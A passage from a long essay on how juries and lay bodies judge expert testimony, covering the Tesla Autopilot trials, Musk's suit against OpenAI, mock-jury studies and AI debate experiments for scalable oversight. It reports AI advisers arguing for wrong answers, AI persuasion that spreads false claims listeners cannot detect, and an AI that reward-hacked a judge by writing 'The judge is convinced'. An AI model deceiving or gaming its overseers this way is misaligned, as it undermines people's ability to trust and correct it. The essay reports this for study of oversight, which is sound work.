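Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

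### The crash in Key Largo

The Tesla trial in Miami, *Benavides v. Tesla*, shows how well jurors can scrutinize an AI system when experts do explain it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides agreed on.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver had to stay alert and ready to take over. The system limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal.

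About a minute later, McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car's cameras and software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

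McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Autopilot warned drivers who didn't keep their hands on the wheel, and locked them out for the rest of the trip if they ignored the warnings too often. The car's log showed that McGee had 23 of these lockouts in three months. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot, on average within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one lockout and was one warning away from another.

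### What the judge let the experts say

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo hired two main experts on the car. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, specialises in the safety of autonomous systems. Alan Moore is a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents. Tesla didn't dispute their qualifications but asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude their testimony as speculation.

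| Opinion | Moore | Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were paying attention | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for | Allowed | Allowed |
| The car detected obstacles but neither warned the driver nor braked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tesla gave drivers too little training | Excluded | Allowed, along with her view that its warnings were inadequate |
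| Using "beta" (unfinished) software created a significant risk | Excluded | Not challenged by Tesla |

Cummings argued that pressure on the steering wheel is a poor measure of whether a driver is watching the road, and that a camera pointed at the driver's face would work better. Tesla replied that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the 20 seconds before the crash, so any delay in its warnings was irrelevant. The detection of his hands helped Cummings's case, because McGee had a hand on the wheel while he was looking for his phone.

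Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each lockout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have lost Autopilot before that day or have paid attention for fear of losing it. Tesla pointed out that a different rule would have changed the timing of all the earlier lockouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been suspended on the day of the crash. Bloom found this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh.

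Moore's other evidence was weaker. He cited an "empirical study" that consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly an empirical study, but allowed Moore to rely on the conversations as professional experience. In doing so, she came close to the habit that the 2023 amendment was meant to correct. But she applied the right standard of proof, and she had better reasons to admit the opinion, because the log supported it and Tesla had later introduced a one-week suspension itself.

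Moore had also spoken to more than 50 owners about training, but Bloom excluded that opinion because Moore couldn't say what training was missing or how it would have helped. Bloom also excluded his opinion on beta software, because when Tesla's lawyers asked Moore to explain it, he replied that it spoke for itself. Bloom removed claims that an expert hadn't explained, but still left the jurors with some weak evidence to assess.

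Tesla also argued that Moore and Cummings would repeat each other. Bloom noted the risk that jurors might settle a disagreement by "counting heads", but found that the two drew on different kinds of expertise. By Goldman's formula, their agreement was still weaker evidence than it seemed, because the plaintiffs' lawyers were very unlikely to call a second expert who disagreed with the first.

### Tesla's answer and the missing data

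Tesla mainly argued that McGee had caused the crash. He had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and had received a warning from the car that it would not brake. The company also argued that no driver-assistance system of that type could have prevented the collision. It said that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use Autopilot, and that in 2019 only General Motors could restrict such a system to suitable roads. Tesla considered the comparison with GM unfair because GM's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

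One of Tesla's experts, Ryan Harrington, ran crash tests in three phases. The plaintiffs objected that the test conditions differed too much from the real crash. Tesla said only the third phase was meant to recreate it. Bloom excluded some of Harrington's evidence and allowed the rest.

The experts' admissions may have been more useful to the jury than their conclusions. An admission that hurts the side paying the expert is strong evidence, as is an alarm from an adviser who leans towards approval. A Tesla expert acknowledged that the company could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, but had chosen not to. On the other side, Moore conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot. He also said he had never concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. Cummings accepted that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot"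 confused drivers.

All this depended on access to the car's data. Moore used its log, and both experts used its video, which showed what the software had detected. According to press reports after the trial, a specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it didn't have. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data its cars would otherwise keep. Neither account establishes that Tesla deleted anything on purpose.

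If the press reports are right, Moore and Cummings could not have done all their work without someone who could recover data from a damaged computer. A plaintiff with less money might have accepted the company's answer. In large injury cases, lawyers can often advance the cost of such help, hoping to recover it from an award, but they have little reason to when the likely damages are small.

### A third of the blame and $243 million

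On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). These sums imply that the jury put the total losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

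The split suggests that the jurors took Tesla's argument about McGee seriously. Marquette Law School points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla. The company had to pay here because the victims were bystanders.

The jurors needed help to understand the log and the video, but engineers are no better placed than jurors to answer some of the questions that followed. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. A jury can reasonably judge what an ordinary consumer would expect. The jurors also had to divide the blame between a careless driver and a company that knew about such carelessness, which is partly a moral question.

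Tesla's marketing made it harder to separate expert questions from lay ones. Cummings cited a Tesla video saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and a 2017 talk in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. Jurors can judge what impression such statements give without an engineer's help. Tesla objected that her opinion on its warnings was really a lay opinion, and the objection had some merit. In the company's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself, a share that a jury could reasonably regard as either alarming or small.

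Marketing probably mattered most for the punitive damages. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the video, and he said Musk's claims hadn't affected his decision to buy the car. Bloom had also dismissed a separate negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial. But Florida allows punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and she held that the marketing, together with evidence on design and warnings, could support such a finding. In closing, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said the very name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

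Most plausibly, the technical evidence established what the car did and what Tesla could have changed, while Tesla's marketing and credibility explain much of the award's size. But this is an inference, and the design evidence could also have supported punishment, since federal investigators had warned Tesla about both driver attention and unsuitable roads before the crash.

### The appeal and the case against the verdict

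Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). It asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

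Business groups and three states filed briefs for Tesla on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, argues that the jurors judged a 2019 car with hindsight. It says that restrictions by road type, cameras that watch the driver and braking for hazards outside the lane were not industry custom then. It adds that extra braking might have caused new accidents, because a car that stops for an imaginary hazard can be hit from behind. The brief warns that companies may leave out useful safety technology if offering some of it exposes them to claims that they should have offered more. It concludes that engineers and safety regulators should oversee reasonable design choices.

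Jurors judge a design knowing that a crash happened, whereas engineers have to choose it before they know which accidents will follow. The criticism is most convincing on braking. Moore himself thought that poor lighting, the angle of the parked car and the Tesla's speed were among the likely reasons the brakes hadn't come on. If the jury held Tesla liable because the car failed to brake, it may have asked for something that no manufacturer could reliably provide in 2019.

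The charge that the jury judged Tesla in hindsight is much weaker on the questions of where Autopilot could be used and how it monitored drivers' attention, because the jury didn't need to invent a safety standard after the event. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes, recommended that manufacturers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, but Tesla didn't respond. Tesla's manual also told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads.

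Leaving the matter to regulators would also have meant a long wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can force recalls, eventually found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled the cars but still didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and the agency opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

The punitive award is easier to attack. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million has no legal basis because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, considers the award evidence that marketing can "inflame" jurors. Yet the firm also says that Bloom enforced the rules on experts rigorously and kept out most of the plaintiffs' evidence about other Tesla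 crashes. If so, the defence is objecting mainly to jurors hearing what Tesla had told the public, rather than to unreliable experts.

Jurors can legitimately consider a company's public statements when they decide whether it deserves punishment. Whether the punitive award was proportionate is a separate question. It was 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the total losses. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to cut the award to three times the compensatory damages if the finding of liability is upheld. Based on Tesla's share, that would be about $128 million.

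### The Riverside jury that sided with Tesla

Another jury, in a California state court in Riverside, had reached the opposite result in October 2023. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway east of Los Angeles, hit a tree and caught fire. Lee died and his two passengers were badly hurt. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear whether Autopilot had been on. After four days of deliberation, the jury voted 9 to 3 that the car had no manufacturing defect.

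The jury found for Tesla by nine votes to three, the minimum majority California requires in a civil case, so one changed vote would have left it without a verdict. Because three jurors heard the same experts and disagreed, the result is weak evidence that the engineering clearly favoured Tesla.

The two verdicts are compatible. The Riverside jurors had to decide whether Autopilot, which may not have been running, had turned the wheel. If the data don't settle this, lay people have little to judge by except the experts' confidence and their own knowledge of the driver. In Miami, both sides accepted that Autopilot had been on to some degree and that the car had detected the obstacles. Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing defect claim, so the trial was about whether Tesla should have designed the system differently or given better warnings.

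This suggests that jurors can better oversee an AI system when the experts can agree on what it did. Jurors still have to judge whether that was acceptable, but they don't have to guess which engineer has read the data correctly. The Miami jury was in this position because the car had recorded so much data and the plaintiffs could obtain it.

Two trials are too few to support a general rule. Jury trials are rare for Tesla because suits over crashes usually end in dismissal or a settlement (Fortune, 2025). The cases that reach a jury may be unusually close, or the plaintiffs' lawyers may be unusually determined. Settlements can also keep the technical evidence from being heard in public.

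### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. In 2024, he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he accused of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict.

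Musk's only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He charged $5,000 an hour, so the 833 euros that the German government budgeted for a works council's AI expert would buy less than a quarter of an hour of his time. Opposing lawyers can easily use such a fee to attack an expert's credibility, but it doesn't show that money determined Russell's opinions. He had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years before the trial.

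The judge barred testimony about scenarios in which AI causes human extinction. This was a different kind of gatekeeping from Bloom's rulings on Moore. A court can exclude even a well-qualified expert's opinion if it has too little to do with the legal claims or might frighten jurors into ignoring them. Musk's claims concerned what OpenAI had promised and what it had done with its nonprofit, so excluding the extinction testimony made sense. Jurors may therefore never have to decide whether AI is safe, even in a trial that attracts attention as a contest over its future.

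On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his suit outside the three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, saying "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

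Russell's evidence had no bearing on that finding. The jury had to decide what Musk knew and when. Jurors can judge that without an expert, using messages, documents and the credibility of the people involved. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

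Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS (2026). Even if he won a new trial, the jury would mainly decide whether OpenAI had wronged a donor. It could decide that correctly without having any say over how OpenAI tests its models or decides to release them.

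## Experiments on laypeople who must judge between experts

The two Tesla verdicts don't show how the jurors weighed the experts they heard. Psychologists study this by staging trials, changing one thing about an expert and comparing the verdicts. AI researchers now run similar experiments because they expect people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The researchers choose questions with known answers so they can measure how often a lay judge is right, which is seldom possible in a real trial.

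### When jurors fall back on credentials

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of an invented trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. One scientist testified for him and another for the company. The worker's expert had either an outstanding career or a modest one, and gave the same evidence either in plain language or in jargon. For example, he said that PCBs caused liver disease in animals in the plain version, and listed conditions such as "hepatomegalocytosis" in the jargon version. The company's expert always had outstanding credentials and used jargon.

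| Share of jurors who found for the worker | Outstanding career | Modest career |
|---|---|---|
| Expert used jargon | 91% | 64% |
| Expert used plain language | 64% | 83% |

An outstanding career helped the worker's expert only when he used jargon. When he used plain language, he did better with a modest career, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the jargon versions, jurors put the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer at 96% on average if he had an outstanding career and 49% if he had a modest one. Cooper and colleagues infer that people who can't follow an argument judge the person making it.

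The verdicts are weaker evidence for this than the estimates. The paper reports the gap between 91% and 64% as highly significant, but those figures are 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in eleven. The jurors also didn't hear cross-examination or discuss the case, and either might have drawn their attention back to the evidence.

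According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded research led by Cooper, jurors' opinions of an expert also depend heavily on whether the expert is paid, and more so when the testimony is complex.

If these findings hold outside the laboratory, a works council can protect itself simply by refusing to vote on the rota tool until the vendor and the council's own data scientist have both explained it in plain language. The explanations may still be wrong, but the nurses will have more to judge than the experts' professional backgrounds.

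### What jurors do in real trials

Real jurors seem to pay more attention to the evidence than the Princeton experiment suggests. In *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they considered both the expert and the content of the testimony. But people don't always know what persuaded them, and few jurors would tell an interviewer that they had simply trusted an expert with prestigious credentials.

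Recordings of deliberations avoid this problem. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews a study by Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions to witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience and a third concerned causation. In the jury room, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

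This is good evidence that jurors engage with what experts say. It's weaker evidence that they ignore credentials, because lawyers normally cover a witness's qualifications at the start, leaving jurors little to ask about them. It also can't show that the juries were right.

Some researchers have assessed juries by comparing their verdicts with judges' views. In a classic American study, the judge agreed with the jury's verdict in 78% of trials. If jurors often failed to understand the experts, one might expect more disagreement in complex cases, but later work found no such increase. Hans finds this reassuring, though she notes that only about 7% of US federal judges majored in science or technology in college. Judges and jurors could therefore agree because the same confident witness had misled them both.

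The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In an asbestos case with a less defensible verdict, an expert for the plaintiffs testified that their lung disease gets worse over time. The jury then awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The defendant had called no witness to explain that the disease varies from person to person. The jurors may have reasoned well from the testimony they heard, but they could not have worked out this missing fact on their own.

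Discussion can help jurors understand the evidence they have. For *Science in the Jury Box* (2010), Hans and four colleagues tested mock jurors on DNA evidence before and after they deliberated. The jurors' understanding improved, and those with less formal education gained the most. Works councils and citizens' assemblies also discuss evidence in groups, so members who don't follow an expert at first may learn from their colleagues.

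### Whether an opposing expert exposes bad science

Courts rely on the opposing side to reveal flaws in an expert's work. The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in 2008, in an experiment that Hans describes. Members of the public read a summary of a criminal trial in which a defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some also read testimony from an opposing prosecution expert.

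The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert, whether the research was good or bad. Jurors convicted more often after reading the opposing testimony, even when it did not address the flaws in the research. They rated the good research above the poor research, but the opposing expert did not make them better at telling the two apart. In an earlier experiment with students, Kovera and others found that cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to quality either.

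A company could exploit this. If the works council's data scientist finds a real fault in the rota tool, the vendor can send an expert who disagrees, and some members may conclude that nobody knows, even if the vendor's expert doesn't rebut the finding.

Other experiments look more favourable to opposing experts. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found in 2021 that a defence expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print excluded the defendant, or that it was too poor for any firm conclusion. A defence expert who discussed methods and error rates had less effect. In a 2024 study, a defence expert who testified about the limits of firearms examination also reduced the influence of the prosecution's examiner.

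These results don't necessarily conflict with Levett and Kovera's, although Hans contrasts the two. Jurors who had merely become sceptical of all experts would also give less weight to the prosecution's evidence. To show that an opposing expert improves judgment, an experiment must find that jurors discount bad evidence more than good evidence. Still, the fingerprint study suggests that an expert does better to offer a definite conclusion about the case than to criticise a method in general. The nurses' data scientist should probably tell the council that the tool leaves the children's ward short in August, and put the general unreliability of forecasting models in an appendix.

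### Experts who lean towards their side

Opposing experts may disagree simply because each side's lawyers chose them for their views. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether being hired also changes an expert's opinion.

Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each participant scored the offenders on two standard instruments for assessing risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence.

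The researchers decided which side each expert appeared to work for, so lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that adversarial allegiance doesn't come only from how lawyers select experts. The experts also used structured instruments, which leave less room for opinion than most reports on an AI system do. Someone who judges whether a fairness gap is "minor" or "serious" has at least as much freedom as someone who rates an offender. However, the experiment did not test software specialists, and an average effect doesn't mean that every expert favored the side they appeared to work for.

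Experts seem unable to detect their own bias toward the side that hires them. Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores to compare with other people's. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, participants still thought that experts in settings unlike their own were the most vulnerable to allegiance. A lay overseer therefore learns little by asking an adviser to promise objectivity. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises later research that links allegiance to weak evidence, so the problem would be worse where a company has withheld data and the expert has to fill the gaps by judgment.

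The council could reduce allegiance by having someone else hire the data scientist without revealing which side asked for the review. That might work for a test on a fixed set of shift data, but it would be much harder to hide the side from an adviser who has to interview nurses and explain the results to the council.

### One adviser or two

AI researchers use two set-ups to study people who know less than their advisers. In *consultancy*, a judge questions one adviser, who argues for one of two possible answers. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses one of the answers.

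A works council that relies on a single data scientist resembles the judge in a consultancy experiment, while a jury is more like the judge of a debate. In consultancy experiments, however, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few real advisers do. Researchers design them this way to learn what happens when an adviser, human or AI, has a reason to mislead.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate as a way to train and supervise AI systems. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, an AI that argues against an equally capable opponent should learn that honest arguments win.

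Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested whether non-experts can judge between experts, mainly with people as the advisers. They recruited 19 participants at New York University, 12 of them from its student debate team. The debaters read science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each, while the judge saw only the question and two answers. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, but people with unlimited time got them right.

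Suppose that a pilot in one of these stories turns her ship around, and the question is why. Debater A defends the correct answer, that she has learned of an epidemic at her destination. Debater B has to argue that she is running out of fuel. A session might go like this:

1. The judge gives each answer a probability of 50%, since she has no way to choose.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement at the same time. Each may use 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlights the quotations, so the judge knows that they are word for word. A quotes a radio message about illness. B quotes the pilot reading a fuel gauge that is almost at zero.
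3. The judge receives both statements together, because a dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay would give them away. She moves to 60% for A and asks whether the ship could have reached the colony. She can stop here, but chooses to continue.
4. A replies by quoting a mechanic who says, two pages later, that the gauge has been broken for weeks. B now has to explain the mechanic's remark or give up the argument.
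5. The judge raises A to 90% and ends the session.

The judge's score is

$$S=\log_2(p)-0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability she finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Here, she continued once and scores about −0.20. If B had been right, she would have given the correct answer only 10% and scored about −3.37. Stopping at once with 50% on each answer scores exactly −1. The rule rewards judges who report their real level of doubt and don't drag out the session.

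In a consultancy with B alone, the judge would have seen the fuel gauge and never heard about the mechanic. She would have had to think to ask whether the gauge worked, and B could have evaded the question.

Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed the consultant 40% of the time. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, where judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start without hearing the consultant. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4 for consultancies.

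Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of wrong debate judgments, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Judges also ended some debates too soon. A quarter of the wrong judgments came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent this.

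Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in the advisers' role and found no clear difference between debate, where judges were 78% accurate, and consultancy, where they were 80% accurate. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Later models were unlikely to share this weakness. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes later experiments in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

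### Why checkable quotations matter

A judge who can't read the story can still trust a highlighted quotation, because the debaters can't invent one. The debaters then argue about what the quotation means, which a non-expert can often follow. Without certified quotations, debater B could have made up a second fuel gauge, and the judge would have had to decide which debater seemed more honest.

Quotations alone are not enough. Consultants in the New York experiment quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, yet the judges they advised were less accurate than those who saw debates. An accurate quotation can mislead if the adviser leaves out what follows it, so judges need an opposing expert who has also read the omitted passage.

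People can also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses conversations between a person and an AI using two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a nurse compares a vendor's claims with old rotas, and these rates are at most 10% and 20%. A false claim then survives one check at most 30% of the time. If it must pass three checks and the errors are independent, it survives less than 3% of the time. But if the nurse misreads the same column each time, the second and third checks add almost nothing.

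In experiments on training AI, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge used the criticism to check claims instead of treating it as more testimony. Most of the benefit came from a single critique. This suggests that, for a lay body on a small budget, one competent outsider who spends a day criticizing the main report could help more than a long series of hearings.

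### What later experiments confirmed

Early follow-up work found that debate helped judges on reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

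Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. They also had judges answer with no adviser. Debate did not consistently beat the judge's own answer unless the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

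Two more recent experiments used human judges and questions closer to public controversy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave each of 507 people a dispute about a little-known development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words.

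| Accuracy of human judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: stories the judge couldn't read | 74% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues: claims about COVID-19 | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues: little-known science and technology | 49% | 58% |

Debate led by about ten points in each experiment, but overall accuracy varied much more. Judges in the New York experiment could question the debaters and rely on certified quotations, while Carro's judges read a finished exchange of short arguments. The variation in accuracy fits the idea that checkable evidence matters, although the experiments also differed in their questions and debaters.

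The newest result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Carro and colleagues report that debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. But judging from the percentages, there were only 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few judges, the final gap between the groups could be due to chance. The debate group also began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. And 58% is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to show that debate makes people reliable on such questions.

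Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining several judges' opinions. When they gave more weight to the post-debate votes of confident judges, groups were right 65% of the time. Discussing the debate with each other didn't help judges, who were right 63% of the time before and 62% afterwards. This is consistent with the finding that deliberation helps jurors understand DNA evidence, because people can understand the arguments better and still choose the wrong side. The discussions also lasted only three to ten minutes. A works council could reasonably ask members to write down their view and their confidence before the meeting starts, so that the first person to speak doesn't determine the outcome.

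In this experiment, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for judges overall. Only about a quarter were that confident, so a lay body that acted only on such judgments would have to leave most questions open or seek more evidence.

Skilled argument can still mislead people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that about 62% of judges sided with a debater whose case deliberately appealed to a cognitive bias. Judges who alluded to the bias in their comments sided with that debater just as often. Only two of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater. Eight judges are too few to prove much, but the result fits Anderson's advice to watch whether a speaker answers objections.

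Replacing the lay judge with a cheaper AI model isn't dependable. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of rebuttal helped a weakened AI judge. An AI adviser trained without an opponent learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced" into its answer.

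### Why inspecting an AI system is harder than judging a story

Both debaters in the reading tests have the full text of the story, which never changes. In a dispute over an AI system, the company usually holds the data, and the other side's expert sees only what the company or a court allows. If only the vendor's expert has evidence like the mechanic's remark about the gauge, nobody will quote it. The crash data in the Miami trial worked rather like certified quotations, but only because the plaintiffs managed to obtain it.

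Many facts about AI systems also can't be shown with a short quotation. Debaters in the New York experiment settled most questions by revealing about 3.5% of the story. But if a rota tool treats part-time nurses badly, the pattern appears only across thousands of shifts, and the result depends on which months and wards the analyst includes. Michael and colleagues doubt that debate will work as well for knowledge that people draw from many examples.

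A certified log entry proves only that the entry is in the log. The judge must still trust someone's claim that the system records every relevant event and that a test resembles ordinary use. In earlier experiments with physics questions, dishonest debaters sometimes made arguments so long that their opponents knew there was an error but couldn't find it. A technical report on a large AI model could easily contain such arguments.

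The reading tests also have an answer key. A works council could in principle have one for whether the tool predicts patient numbers accurately, but not for whether the new rota is fair. In 91% of the New York debates, the judge began close to 50–50. Nurses who have already worked under a bad rota won't begin so undecided, and the vendor can probably afford a better debater. The accuracy figures from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a works council would be right, although they give it a good reason to hear a second expert.

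### AI as the lay overseer's adviser

A works council that can't afford a second expert could use an AI system instead. An AI adviser costs little and can answer a question the night before a vote. It could put the vendor's forty pages into plain language, which would help with the problem Cooper and colleagues identified, and draft questions about the fairness score.

People can benefit from an AI adviser that makes mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard questions and an unreliable chatbot. With its help, these people did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot alone, so they must have accepted some of its help and rejected some of its errors. However, the chatbot was not trying to persuade them.

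An AI that tries to persuade people can be very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Each conversation had one persuader and one listener. The debaters moved listeners' agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

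AI's lead came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted.

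Listeners could barely tell whether those claims were true. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Most of the persuasive effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a works council may have to vote within weeks.

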